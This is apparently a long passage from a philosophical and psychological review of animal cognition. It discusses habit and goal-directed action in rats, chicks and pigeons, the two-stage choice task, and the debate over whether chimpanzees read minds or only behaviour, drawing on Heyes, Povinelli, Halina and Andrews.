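During training, students won coins in 60 percent of the seconds in which they pressed a key and never when they didn't, so ΔP, the difference between the two rates, was 0.6. In the test, they still won coins 60 percent of the time when they pressed, but 90 percent of the time when they didn't, so ΔP was −0.3. One shape on the screen had appeared in 24 blocks of training and another in six. In the first of three experiments, students pressed about 90 percent of the time for both shapes before the test, then 38 percent for the overtrained shape and 36 percent for the other during it. None of the three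 experiments found an effect of overtraining.

People may form habits in these tasks but suppress them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues mention experiments in which participants fell back on old responses when they had to respond very quickly, but chose correctly when they had longer. The evidence is also mixed. *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, published in August 2026, reported diverging results from a devaluation task and a task that changed which response went with which cue, though different people did the two tasks.

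### Animals that chase their food away

The belief criterion is hardest to meet when an experimenter reverses the contingency, so that the usual act prevents the reward. On an omission schedule, for example, the animal gets food only if it withholds a given act.

*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes something close to this with 40 hungry chicks, four days old at the start. Each chick stood in a narrow alley with a familiar food cup, and a tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so it moved two steps away when a chick took one step towards it, and caught up with a chick that walked away. For the others, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

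The chicks that had to walk away from the food did badly, even with ten trials a day for ten days. They reached the cup within a minute on 35 percent of trials when only the cup moved, and on 22 percent when all their visible surroundings moved with it. The chicks with the slower cup succeeded on 99 and 94 percent. When Hershberger switched the device off, nearly every chick walked straight to the food.

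Heyes and Dickinson argued from this experiment that a chick's approach to food is not intentional, however purposeful it looks, because the chicks kept approaching even when this drove the food away. Hershberger instead thinks that a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and automatically makes the leg movements that normally bring this about. On his view, the chick has something like a goal but can't change how it pursues it.

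One chick did succeed on 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the alley with its head up, facing some glitter tape on the wall above the cup, and lowered its head only when the tape was directly in front of it. Whenever it looked down too early, it chased the cup away like the others. It might have worked out what its movements caused, but reward could also have strengthened this odd way of walking without any belief, so success under a reversed contingency wouldn't have proved much either.

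In 1995, the philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to the conclusion about the chicks. They argued that the chicks reached the food on around 30 percent of trials, which might be enough to maintain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* with the record of a single pigeon on an omission schedule. A small visual signal had always preceded food, and the pigeon had started pecking at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked the signal.

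1. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing.
2. Since the signal no longer came before food, the pecking died away.
3. Food now followed the signal again, because the pigeon was not pecking.
4. The pigeon went back to pecking, and lost the food again.

It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely. No peck was rewarded, so occasional rewards could not have been maintaining a belief that pecking works. Pecking recovered after the pigeon had been rewarded for not pecking, which is the opposite of what a belief about the effects of pecking ought to produce.

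This seems to me a strong reply as far as pigeons are concerned, but it is equally bad news for operant learning.

The pigeons got food only when they didn't peck, so reward should have taught them to hold back. The cycle makes more sense as Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another, whatever the animal does. Pigeons tend to peck at signals of food, as Jill did at the partition when Jack was about to press THANK YOU.

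Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, found that chicks do this even if they have never fed themselves. The experimenters force-fed them from hatching and kept them from ever approaching or touching food or water. The chicks still approached a lit key that signalled food or water and made feeding or drinking movements at it, but they didn't do so when it signalled sand. Nobody had ever rewarded them for pecking, so neither operant learning nor a belief about what pecking achieves plausibly explains their behaviour.

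### Why an animal with beliefs might fail

Allen and Bekoff also object that a researcher can always explain away a failed test by changing her assumptions about the animal's other beliefs and desires. Heyes and Dickinson agree that no single experiment is decisive, and give an example in which their own criteria could easily mislead.

Suppose a hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution and is then made thirsty instead. Dickinson and Dawson found in the late 1980s that this switch changes rats' pressing only if they have already had a chance to consume sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Apparently a rat has to learn by tasting what sugar solution is worth to it when it is thirsty. If a rat without this experience pressed just as before, an experimenter might conclude that its pressing was not intentional. But its desire for the solution hasn't yet changed in the way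 she supposes, so the test can't show whether it acts on desires.

Illness can work in the same way. Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once after sucrose, and found that they later pressed less only if they had tasted sucrose again before the test. Robert Rescorla, however, found an effect of a single illness without a second taste, so the second taste is not always necessary. As with the students who may still have wanted their food, a researcher who finds no effect of devaluation needs separate evidence that the animal's desire changed.

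Heyes and Dickinson nevertheless warn against too much caution in rejecting belief explanations. Even a sunflower turning to the light can be described in terms of what it wants, but that description would explain very little if no result could count against it. They suspect that appeals to evolution and natural surroundings, which Allen and Bekoff thought the criteria neglected, will protect belief explanations from disproof. Evolution makes much behaviour look sensible in the conditions where it evolved, whether or not the animal understands what it is doing. So Heyes and Dickinson want to see animals in situations where the normal contingencies no longer hold.

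Allen and Bekoff also doubt that beliefs and desires affect behaviour only through reasoning about how to get something. A woman who believes that someone has caught her lying may blush, but not in order to achieve anything, and her blushing would fail both criteria. Heyes and Dickinson reply by asking how anyone could tell such behaviour from behaviour that involves no beliefs. That is a fair challenge to someone who claims to have found a belief, but it doesn't show that an animal that fails the tests has no beliefs.

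Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, argues against fixing a definition before doing the experiments. Chemists first identified gold by its colour, density and hardness, and improved on this list once they understood atoms. One could likewise treat the two criteria as a rough way of sorting behaviour that later work may revise.

### A choice in two stages

An experimenter can test each animal only briefly after devaluation, because animals soon stop pressing the lever when it brings no reward. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues wanted to measure planning on every trial, and they introduced a way to do so in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011).

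On each trial a person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and a blue screen 30 percent of the time, and B has the reverse odds. On either screen she makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so she has to keep learning.

The revealing trials are those with an unlikely transition. Say she picks A, lands on the blue screen and wins. Suppose also that everything had seemed worth 0.5 to her before, and that her learning rate is 0.2. If she is a simple model-free learner, the win raises the score of A from 0.5 to 0.6, so she will tend to choose A again. If she plans, the win raises the value of the blue screen to 0.6, and she works out the first choice afresh:

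V(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

V(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

She should now switch to B, even though she just won after choosing A. Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would if they were partly planning.

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan then showed, in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), that simple learners can produce the planner's pattern. Part of the trouble was statistical. Some apparently harmless changes to the task create correlations between a learner's scores at the start of a trial and what happens during it, and an analysis that compares each trial with the next can then mistake a model-free learner for a planner. A better analysis corrects this. But they also simulated learners that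 the better analysis would not expose. One of these used the end of the previous trial as a cue, and could learn a separate habit for each of the four possible endings:

- after a win on the pink screen, choose A
- after a loss on the pink screen, choose B
- after a win on the blue screen, choose B
- after a loss on the blue screen, choose A

This learner never predicts where A or B will lead, yet it switches to B after winning on the blue screen, as the planner does. Another of their learners inferred which screen was currently better and had a habit for each case. Such habits would take a while to learn, so they are a particular worry with animals, which usually need a lot of training on the task.

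Like Epstein's pigeons, the simulations show only what could produce the behaviour, not what did. They also suggest an experiment in which A suddenly starts leading mostly to blue and B mostly to pink. A planner can adjust as soon as it notices the change, but the four habits all become wrong and the learner has to replace them one by one. Akam and colleagues later built such reversals into a task for mice, published in 2021. A learner that inferred both the better screen and the current direction of the transitions could in principle have habits for every combination, but it would then be tracking much of what a planner needs to know.

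Kool, Cushman and Gershman showed in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) that planning earns hardly any extra money in Daw and colleagues' original task, so people who don't plan may have little reason to. Feher da Silva and Hare, in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), gave participants fuller instructions and found that they behaved almost entirely like planners. Their simulations also showed that someone who plans but misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of planner and habitual learner. The mixed pattern that Daw and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to confusion about the rules.

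### What a rat needs in order to pass

To pass the two-lever test, a rat must have stored the fact that the left lever delivers pellets in particular, and must combine this with its new dislike of pellets. A running score isn't enough. Passing rules out the idea that reward merely strengthened pressing, but it doesn't rule out every learned explanation, because the rat learned what the lever delivers from exposure to a contingency. Whether the learned connection between lever and pellets is a belief depends partly on what one thinks beliefs are.

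The rat also need not do the calculation at the moment it chooses. In the early 1990s the computer scientist Richard Sutton described programs that rehearse remembered actions between real ones and use the rehearsals to update the score they keep for each action. A rat that did this after its illness could already have a low score for the left lever when it returned to the levers, and could then choose by the scores alone. To lower that score, it would still need to remember that the left lever delivers pellets, so this alternative changes when the rat calculates more than what it needs to know.

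The experiments by Balleine and colleagues raise a more serious doubt. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Half then received lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, immediately afterwards. The other half received it six hours later, when it no longer puts rats off the sucrose. In a test without rewards the next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting sucrose again after the illness reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

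Balleine and colleagues think that a Pavlovian process influences the action closest to the food reward, while the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting the food. If they are right, a rat can pass a devaluation test on the later action for much the same reason that a pigeon pecks at a signal, so the earlier action is better evidence that the rat is pressing or pulling because of what it wants.

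Some philosophers would ask for more flexibility than a lever test requires. Chappell (2005), in *What Behaviour is About*, argues that a belief should respond to several kinds of evidence and be useful for many different goals. Ants carry dead nest-mates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, which forms as the bodies decay, and they will also drag out a struggling live ant daubed with it. The case that ants have a concept of death would be much stronger if they learned to distrust the acid and check for other signs of death. By this standard, a rat shows little flexibility when it reduces one kind of press after a single change in the value of one food.

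Allen asks whether an animal can treat its own perceptions as mistaken. He describes male vervet monkeys that were gentler with an infant when they could see its mother watching through glass than when a metal sheet or a one-way mirror hid her. When the animals were reunited, the mothers' aggression towards the males depended on what the mothers had seen, including through the mirror. After only a few such experiences, males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant. Allen thinks the males may have distinguished seeming to be unobserved from actually being unobserved. He acknowledges that this is an anecdote, and the males had also had a chance to learn that aggression follows when the mirror is present.

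## Chimpanzees competing for food

The vervets in Allen's anecdote behaved as if they cared whether the infant's mother could see them. Kaminski and colleagues note that many promising reports from the wild involved competition between animals, whereas almost all the laboratory experiments with negative results required apes to cooperate with a human, for instance by interpreting a pointing gesture. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello therefore made chimpanzees compete with each other for food. Much of the later research on mindreading in animals follows their design, and critics usually have this design in mind when they argue that no such experiment could reveal a mindreader.

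### What the dominant saw

Hare, Call and colleagues described the first experiments in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), where "conspecifics" are members of the same species. A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food in it. Dominants took virtually everything they could easily see and reach. Sometimes, though, one piece lay on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where only she could see it. Subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the one in the open. On some trials the subordinate had a small head start, so she had to choose before the dominant came in and could not simply avoid whatever the dominant was walking towards.

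Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, went on to ask whether a subordinate also takes account of what the dominant saw a little earlier. Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with more dominant animals. An experimenter put a piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth bags, so the dominant could not see it when the competition began. The subordinate watched everything, but the dominant's view depended on her door, which was in one of four arrangements:

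- closed while the experimenter hid the fruit
- open while the experimenter hid the fruit
- open while the experimenter hid the fruit, then closed while the fruit moved to the other bag
- open during both the hiding and the move

The experimenters then shut the dominant's door in every case. They let the dominant in when the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage, or after 30 seconds if she had not moved. Each pair had four trials of each kind.

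Eight of the nine subordinates got more food when the dominant had not seen the food being hidden than when she had, and one did equally well either way. The result was the same when the comparison was whether she had seen the food being moved. Performance did not detectably change over four sessions, so the subordinates were probably not learning what to do during the experiment.

In a second experiment, each of eight subordinates saw a dominant watch food being hidden, and the dominant's door then closed for 90 seconds. When it reopened, the subordinate faced either the same dominant or a different one, who had been in the next cage and had not seen the hiding. Seven subordinates got more food against the new dominant, and the eighth did equally well against both.

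A third experiment failed to show that subordinates clearly preferred food whose location the dominant didn't know. There was one piece of food behind each bag, and the dominant knew where only one of them was. Hare and colleagues thought the experiment failed partly because many dominants had started following the subordinate to whichever bag she approached. They did so on 34 percent of trials, and when a dominant will follow the subordinate anyway, what the dominant saw hardly matters. Keeping track of two pieces may also have been too difficult for the subordinates.

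The amount of food a subordinate gets is an unreliable measure of what she understands because, as Heyes points out, a dominant that knows where the food is will probably reach it faster, so the subordinate may get less whatever she thinks. Whether she approaches at all is a better measure, because she decides this while the dominant's door is still shut. The evidence from this measure is weaker. Subordinates held back more often when the dominant had seen the food being hidden than when she had not, but the differences were not statistically significant when the food had moved or when the competitor had changed.

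A simple rival explanation is that a dominant staring at food frightens the subordinate off. Hare and colleagues reject this because the dominant watched the first hiding whether or not she saw the food being moved, so she should have been equally frightening in both cases. But the difference in approaches between those cases could easily be due to chance, which weakens their reply. Their second reply draws on the experiments of 2000, in which subordinates chose between the two places at random when only the dominant could see where the food was. Nothing in her behaviour, then, seemed to drive them away from the food.

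Hare and colleagues suggested that a subordinate chimpanzee notices what her rival can see while the food is being hidden, and later "rewinds the tape" and acts as if the rival were looking at that scene now. They did not claim that chimpanzees have a human-like theory of mind. Seven years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand others in terms of perceptions and goals, but that there was no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

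### The attempt to repeat the experiments

In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) tried to repeat the experiments of 2000 with seven chimpanzees in Louisiana, six of which were subordinate to at least one other. As in the original experiments, subordinates usually got more of the hidden food than of the visible food. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli argue that this is irrelevant because the dominant tends to take the visible piece and leave the hidden one, so they looked instead at which piece the subordinate reached for first.

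In their first full test with barriers, the subordinate favoured the hidden piece in four of 19 pairs and the visible piece in eight. In a second version, with an extra barrier as a distraction, the numbers were six and three. In a third, where subordinates had less to fear because they reached through a hole in a transparent door, the numbers were six and five. There was no significant preference for the hidden piece in any of these experiments.

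Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli proposed another reason why a subordinate might go for food behind a barrier. Low-ranking chimpanzees get used to feeding along walls and other structures, out of the way of dominants, so they may like food that is next to something. To test this, the experimenters turned the barrier sideways, so that it stood beside the food without hiding it. Subordinates favoured the food by the barrier in ten pairs and the food in the open in four. When the barrier did hide the food, the numbers were nine and five. This similarity seems to count against the idea that subordinates care about what the dominant can see. But when the experimenters repeated both conditions, the preference largely disappeared in each, so the results gave little support to the feeding-habit explanation either.

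Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli tested only six subordinates. Because of an error in an early draft of the original paper, they also put the two pieces of food closer together than Hare and colleagues had, so a subordinate could occasionally reach for both at once. They did not repeat the 2001 experiments, which varied what the dominant had seen earlier. Their results are a reason to be cautious about the size and reliability of the effect, but they are not strong evidence that it doesn't exist. Many positive results followed, a large share of them from Tomasello and Call's group in Leipzig. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, reports that most comparative psychologists came to accept that apes understand something about seeing. By then Povinelli had moved to a different objection, which would apply even if every experiment had worked.

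### Povinelli and Vonk's argument

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue roughly as follows.

1. A chimpanzee cannot observe what another chimpanzee has seen. To conclude that the dominant saw the food, it has to start from something visible, such as that she was present and facing the food.
2. This conclusion helps the subordinate only if it also expects a dominant that has seen food to go after it.
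3. So a mindreading subordinate must already recognise a certain kind of visible situation and know what dominants tend to do next.
4. A subordinate that recognised the same situations and expected the same behaviour, but never thought about seeing, would make the same choices.
5. The choices therefore don't show whether the subordinate thinks about seeing.
6. A new control condition changes the visible situation, and the same argument then applies to the new situation.

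When experimenters move the food while the dominant's door is shut, the subordinate may think that the dominant doesn't know where the food is. Or it may think only that the dominant wasn't there, facing the food, when it was put in its present place, and that dominants who weren't there are less likely to go after it. When a newcomer replaces the dominant, the subordinate needs to remember only which of the two was present when the food was put there. Povinelli and Vonk predict that if researchers keep adding controls of this kind, "Control will chase control with no end in sight".

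They credit the subordinate with abstract concepts rather than a learned chain of rewarded responses, and they criticise other sceptics for assuming that such a chain is the only alternative to mindreading. On their account, the chimpanzee groups instances of pursed lips and bristling hair together as a threat display and expects a charge or a blow, so it does not have to learn separately what follows each one. The rule about dominants and food is also abstract, and a chimpanzee could have worked it out from years of watching others, or inherited part of it.

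The subordinates could have already had the rule before the experiment, so their failure to improve over four sessions does not rebut Povinelli and Vonk's argument. That argument casts doubt only on whether chimpanzees have beliefs about the dominant's mind, not on whether they have beliefs at all.

Povinelli and Vonk also propose that humans and chimpanzees inherited the same system for finding patterns in behaviour, and that humans later evolved a second system that interprets those patterns in terms of mental states. If so, chimpanzees would do many of the things we do, and we would attribute mindreading to them whether or not they had it. Their argument does not depend on this account, which shows that chimpanzees could read behaviour without reading minds but is not evidence that they do.

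### A recipe for rival explanations

The philosopher Robert Lurz and others have turned the argument into a general method for constructing a rival to any hypothesis that an animal predicts behaviour by mindreading. Roche explains the method clearly in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*.

1. Write down the mental state that the animal supposedly attributes to someone.
2. Write down the visible facts from which it supposedly infers that state.
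3. Write down the behaviour that it expects from anyone in that state.
4. Delete the mental state, and suppose that the animal connects the visible facts directly with the behaviour.

In Heyes's example of the two chimpanzees, the recipe deletes Al's thought that Bert sees the predator and connects Bert's open eyes and clear line of sight directly with his running. If s stands for the visible facts, m for the mental state and b for the behaviour, the recipe replaces

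s → m → b

with

s → b

Philosophers call the second explanation a complementary behaviour-reading hypothesis. The logical problem is finding an experiment that can distinguish it from the first.

Fear of a staring dominant and a liking for food near walls are more ordinary rival explanations. They rely on cues that a mindreader wouldn't use, so an experimenter can hold those cues constant and see whether the effect survives. This doesn't work with a complementary hypothesis, because removing the visible facts in s also removes a mindreader's grounds for thinking that the dominant saw anything.

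Each result has the same probability under both hypotheses, so no result changes the odds between them. But the prior odds need not be even, because the recipe only describes a rule, and an animal must still learn or inherit it. A subordinate that has lived for years among dominants has probably had plenty of chances to learn what they do with food they have been facing. It would be much harder to explain how it knew what others do in a situation that neither it nor its ancestors had met. Povinelli and Vonk accept this and propose a test in which the chimpanzee knows only from its own experience which of two coloured buckets it can see through.

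Roche warns that the recipe may work even in that case. Suppose a teacher shows a student two lines of equal length that look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines look unequal to the teacher too, and she predicts that the student will call them unequal. She may have thought about how they look to the student, or she may have connected how they look to her directly with what the student will say. An animal that made the direct connection would use knowledge of its own mind to predict what others will do, without attributing any mental state to them.

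### Nine links instead of twenty

Andrew Whiten, a psychologist who has studied deception in primates, suggested in the 1990s that a mindreader would differ from a behaviour-reader in how it organises its knowledge. Heyes explains the idea by comparing it to thirst. Rats press a lever for water more often after hours without water, a meal of dry food or an injection of salt solution. Each of these also makes them drink more and tolerate more bitter quinine in the water. Psychologists suppose that all the causes produce thirst, an intervening variable that produces all the effects, rather than connecting every cause with every effect. Whiten proposed that a mindreading chimpanzee does something similar when it thinks of a rival as knowing where the food is.

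An animal has fewer links to learn if it connects cues to decisions through one intermediate state. Suppose five cues can show that the dominant knows where some food is: she hid it herself, watched someone else hide it, watched it move, looked behind the bag, or watched another animal glance repeatedly at the place. Suppose her knowledge matters for four decisions: whether to approach, whether to wait until she leaves, whether to pretend that the place is empty, and whether to give a food call. An animal that learns each connection separately needs 5 × 4 = 20 links. If all the cues lead to one intermediate state, which then guides all the decisions, the animal needs only 5 + 4 = 9. A sixth cue would add four links for the first animal and one for the second.

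Researchers could test this by teaching a chimpanzee that a new cue matters for one of the decisions and seeing whether it immediately takes the cue into account in the other three. If it relies on separate links, it should have to learn that the cue matters for each of those decisions separately.

Heyes doubts that the experiment would be so clear. A new cue may look like an old one, and the animal may then treat them alike without considering what another animal knows. The animal may also have encountered the two cues together. For example, an animal that hides food in a place will often glance there, so a chimpanzee could associate the glancing with the hiding. Experiments with rats suggest that one of two associated events can evoke a representation of the other, and that the animal can then learn about the absent event. Separate associations could therefore extend to a cue that the animal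 had never learned about directly.

A more basic difficulty is that the intermediate state need not be about a mind. It could be "she has been in line with the food" or just "she will go to that bag". Five cues could lead to either state, and either could guide four decisions, so the behaviour-reader would also need only nine links. Whiten's count is a good argument against a long list of separate habits, but Povinelli and Vonk never proposed such a list. They explicitly describe their abstract categories of behaviour as intervening variables.

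According to Halina, Derek Penn and Povinelli nevertheless conceded in a 2007 paper that an animal would be using information about mental states if it grouped visibly different patterns of behaviour together because the same mental state lay behind them. On that definition, an experiment like the one above could provide evidence of mindreading, provided the cues had nothing visible in common. Whether the definition is too generous depends on what it takes to represent a mental state, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner regards as the real issue.

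### Parsimony

Morgan's canon, Lloyd Morgan's rule in favour of "lower" explanations, is hard to apply here, even for someone who accepts it. A category that covers turned heads, shut doors, barriers and rivals that have since left the room is not obviously a lower achievement than a simple concept of seeing.

Both sides also claim that their explanation is simpler in other ways. Povinelli and Vonk argue that behaviour-reading requires less of the animal, because a mindreader must represent the dominant's mind as well as her behaviour. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, argue that mindreading lets the scientist use fewer hypotheses. One hypothesis about seeing covers many experiments, while each behaviour rule covers only some of them and the rules seem ad hoc. They add that there is rarely concrete evidence that the animals had the experiences they would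 have needed to learn the rules.

The philosopher Elliott Sober tried to turn this disagreement into an experiment. His proposal, which Andrews (2016) describes in *Snipping or Editing?*, combines two tasks that Alicia Melis and colleagues gave to chimpanzees in 2006. In one, a chimpanzee could steal food from a human competitor by reaching through a clear or an opaque tunnel, and usually chose the opaque one. In the other, it could open a noisy or a quiet trapdoor, and usually chose the quiet one. A behaviour-reader presumably has separate rules for tunnels and noise, whereas a mindreader could make both choices because it thinks the competitor might notice. Sober therefore expects a mindreader that succeeds in one task to be more likely to succeed in the other, even after the experimenter has accounted for the visible and audible conditions. For a behaviour-reader, success in one task should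 then be independent of success in the other.

With invented numbers, suppose that a chimpanzee chooses the opaque tunnel 70 percent of the time and the quiet door 70 percent of the time. If the choices are independent, it will get both right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of paired trials. Now suppose that on 60 percent of occasions it is thinking about whether the competitor will notice, and then gets each task right 90 percent of the time. On the other occasions it manages only 40 percent. It still gets each task right 70 percent of the time overall, but its chance of getting both right is

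0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.55

An experimenter would need several hundred paired trials to detect this difference reliably, and would also have to rule out other things that could affect both tasks, such as how alert or hungry the chimpanzee was.

Andrews thinks that even a clear correlation would not show whether chimpanzees read minds or only behaviour, because a behaviour-reader could have a unifying concept too. A chimpanzee might learn that it gets food when nobody detects it. Detecting something here only means responding to its presence, as litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. The chimpanzee could then class opaque tunnels and quiet doors together, and would show the same correlation as a mindreader. Since chimpanzees that live in groups all hear noises and watch each other's movements, Andrews sees no reason to think that a behaviour-reader would have to learn more separate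 facts than a mindreader.

Sober's test could therefore count against a behaviour-reader with separate rules for sights and sounds, but not against every behaviour-reader. Appealing to simplicity does not solve the logical problem either. If we can explain the chimpanzee's choices without mindreading, that is a reason not to assert that it reads minds, but it is not evidence that it doesn't.

### Whether mindreading is a special case

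Halina accepts that no single experiment can exclude the complementary hypothesis, but denies that this is a flaw in research on animals. She compares the problem to the theoretician's dilemma, which the philosopher Carl Hempel discussed in 1958. Suppose a physicist calculates the magnetic field from the position of a magnet, then uses the field to predict how a compass needle will turn. If the theory works, there must be a regular connection between the magnet and the needle, and one can state that connection directly without mentioning the field. The same is true of any successful theory about things we cannot observe, but physicists don't conclude that they have no evidence for magnetic fields.

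A mindreader can't observe mental states directly, so it has to infer them from visible facts, as a physicist infers unobservable entities. If its predictions are good, there will be a rule that connects those facts directly with the behaviour. Halina calls the demand to exclude that rule "second-order behaviorism". Skinner wanted psychologists to explain animal behaviour without unobservable states, and Povinelli's argument extends that restriction to how animals predict each other's behaviour.

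In her view, evidence of mindreading comes from many experiments taken together. The philosopher John Stuart Mill recommended comparing varied situations that have the same outcome and looking for the one thing they have in common. Chimpanzees respond in similar ways to someone who faces away from an object, someone who faces it with closed eyes and someone behind an opaque barrier. These situations look quite different, but in all of them the person cannot see the object, so this is probably what the chimpanzees are responding to.

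The comparison with Hempel's puzzle isn't perfect. Hempel thought that scientists may keep unobservable entities in their theories if those entities serve the aims of science. But whether a chimpanzee thinks about seeing is a fact about the chimpanzee, and describing it as doing so could be useful even if it doesn't. Halina could fairly reply that whether magnetic fields exist is also a fact, and that the success of theories about them is our best evidence that they do.

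Lurz answers more specifically that the situations do share a visible feature. In each of them, the object is outside the person's direct line of gaze, and an animal could work that out from eyes, barriers and positions without any idea of what it is like to see. Halina replies that if sceptics can find a cue common to all the experiments, they will have undermined the evidence, but only as an ordinary confound would. Researchers could then look for a case in which either the cue or the mental state is present without the other. That may be difficult for simple seeing, because line of gaze follows the mental state so closely, and Lurz thinks that the logical problem has no solution in that case.

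*Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* (Andrews, 2005) uses a test for young children to show that the logical problem threatens much more than research on chimpanzees. A child watches a puppet called Maxi put his chocolate in a box and leave. His mother moves the chocolate to a cupboard, Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks where Maxi will look. Most four-year-olds say the box, and psychologists have long taken this to show that they understand false beliefs. But a child who had learned only that people look for things where they left them would give the same answer. If an experiment provides no evidence whenever such a rule could explain its result, then this test provides none either.

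Povinelli and Vonk could accept that conclusion about the test, since older children also talk about what people think. Andrews points out that we rely on this wider evidence for humans, not on any one experiment, and asks for the same standard for chimpanzees. Her argument and Halina's reply together seem to me the best answer to the in-principle objection. They make a good case that evidence for mindreading doesn't require an experiment that excludes the complementary hypothesis, though they don't provide one.

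### Severe tests

In a second paper, *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina (2015) goes further and argues that the experiments support mindreading but not behaviour-reading, even though the results fit both. She relies on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that would probably have shown a hypothesis to be false if it were.

Suppose you weigh a runner before and after a marathon, and the scale shows 50 kilograms both times. This is good evidence that she didn't lose more than five kilograms. The reading is also consistent with her losing no more than half a kilogram, but it is no evidence for that if the scale registers only changes of a kilogram or more, because it would have shown the same weight if she had lost slightly more than half a kilogram.

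Halina thinks the mindreading hypothesis has passed severe tests, because it predicted differences between conditions, and those differences might not have appeared. The behaviour-reading hypothesis made no prediction that could have failed in this way. If subordinates had ignored what the dominant saw, sceptics would have counted that as support. When subordinates didn't ignore it, sceptics added a rule to fit the result. Halina likens this to firing at a board and then drawing the target around the holes.

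This is a fair criticism of anyone who says only that some rule must explain the results, but it is less fair to a specific complementary hypothesis. The recipe uses only the mindreading hypothesis, not the results, so before the experiment began a sceptic could have written down the rule about dominants that were present and facing the food. If the subordinates had ignored the dominant's door, both the claim that they follow this rule and the claim that they read minds would have failed. Defenders of mindreading don't always accept a negative result as a failure either, as Hare and colleagues' explanation of their third experiment shows. Halina herself mentions in a footnote that journals are less willing to publish negative results, which makes a run of successes look more impressive than it is.

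The mindreading hypothesis also has trouble meeting Mayo's standard. It would be false if the complementary hypothesis were true, but the experiment would still come out as if the subordinates were mindreaders. Suppose that a chimpanzee that isn't a mindreader has a 50 percent chance of using the complementary rule. Then if the mindreading hypothesis is false, the experiment can't have much more than a 50 percent chance of showing that, however carefully the experimenters control everything else.

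The value of further experiments depends on whether a chimpanzee without mindreading would need a different rule to pass each one. If five experiments each required a different rule, and the chimpanzee had an independent 50 percent chance of having each rule, its chance of having all five would be only about 3 percent. A long and varied series of successes would be strong evidence of mindreading in that case. But if one concept, such as line of gaze, covered all five experiments, the chance would stay at 50 percent. Severe testing therefore strengthens the case against a behaviour-reader that relies on many separate rules, but it does not answer the in-principle objection.

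Halina also says that a rival explanation should have some independent support before researchers spend time and money excluding it. By this standard, the suggestion that a dominant might frighten a subordinate away deserved attention, because people already knew that subordinates are afraid of dominants. A rule invented after the results came in deserves much less. This is sensible advice about which experiments to do next, but a rival explanation could still be true even if nobody has yet looked for evidence of it.

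### Clearer theories and better controls

Heyes agrees with Halina that talk of behaviour-reading is too loose, but she is much less impressed by the experiments. She complains that sceptics take their rules from common sense. The psychologist Josef Perner formulated one such rule: if someone sees an object go into one place and doesn't look when it moves to another, he will go to the first place to get it. They count any conditional statement that mentions behaviour and leaves out mental states as a behaviour rule, whether or not there is evidence that animals learn such rules. This allows so many rules that experiments can't exclude them all. She finds it odd that some people who call the problem logical also propose experiments to solve it.

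Instead, she wants rival explanations that come from research on learning, memory and attention. For example, what psychologists know about how animals generalise from one cue to another limits what a rival explanation may assume. A hypothesis that uses such knowledge makes its own predictions and can turn out to be wrong.

She also wants experimenters to return to training followed by transfer tests, which can reveal the cues an animal uses. Her model is an experiment that Povinelli and colleagues published in 1990. A chimpanzee could see that someone was putting food under one of four cups, but not which one. One trainer was in the room at the time and another came in afterwards, and each then pointed to a cup. Two chimpanzees learned to choose the cup that the first trainer pointed to. They might have understood that he had seen where the food was, or simply learned to follow whoever had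 been in the room. So in the transfer test both trainers stayed in the room, one with a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees did better than chance, but a later analysis found that they had been guessing in the first five. They had apparently learned during the test to avoid the trainer with the bag, rather than understanding from the start that he could not see the food being hidden.

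Heyes also recommends replacing the other animal with a lifeless object in control conditions, and testing species that are unlikely to be mindreaders. If such a species behaved the same way as chimpanzees, the behaviour would be poor evidence of mindreading.

Mindreading also needs a clearer definition. Call and Tomasello describe chimpanzees as understanding what another "registers" and not just what it is facing, but Heyes thinks they don't explain the difference clearly enough to test. She prefers an account by Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly, in which a simple mindreader keeps track of where another animal last encountered an object and expects it to act as if the object were still there. If the dominant last encountered the fruit behind the left bag, and the fruit is now behind the right one, the subordinate should expect the dominant to go left. The subordinate can do this without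 any concept of belief, just as an animal can avoid rotten food without knowing what makes it harmful.

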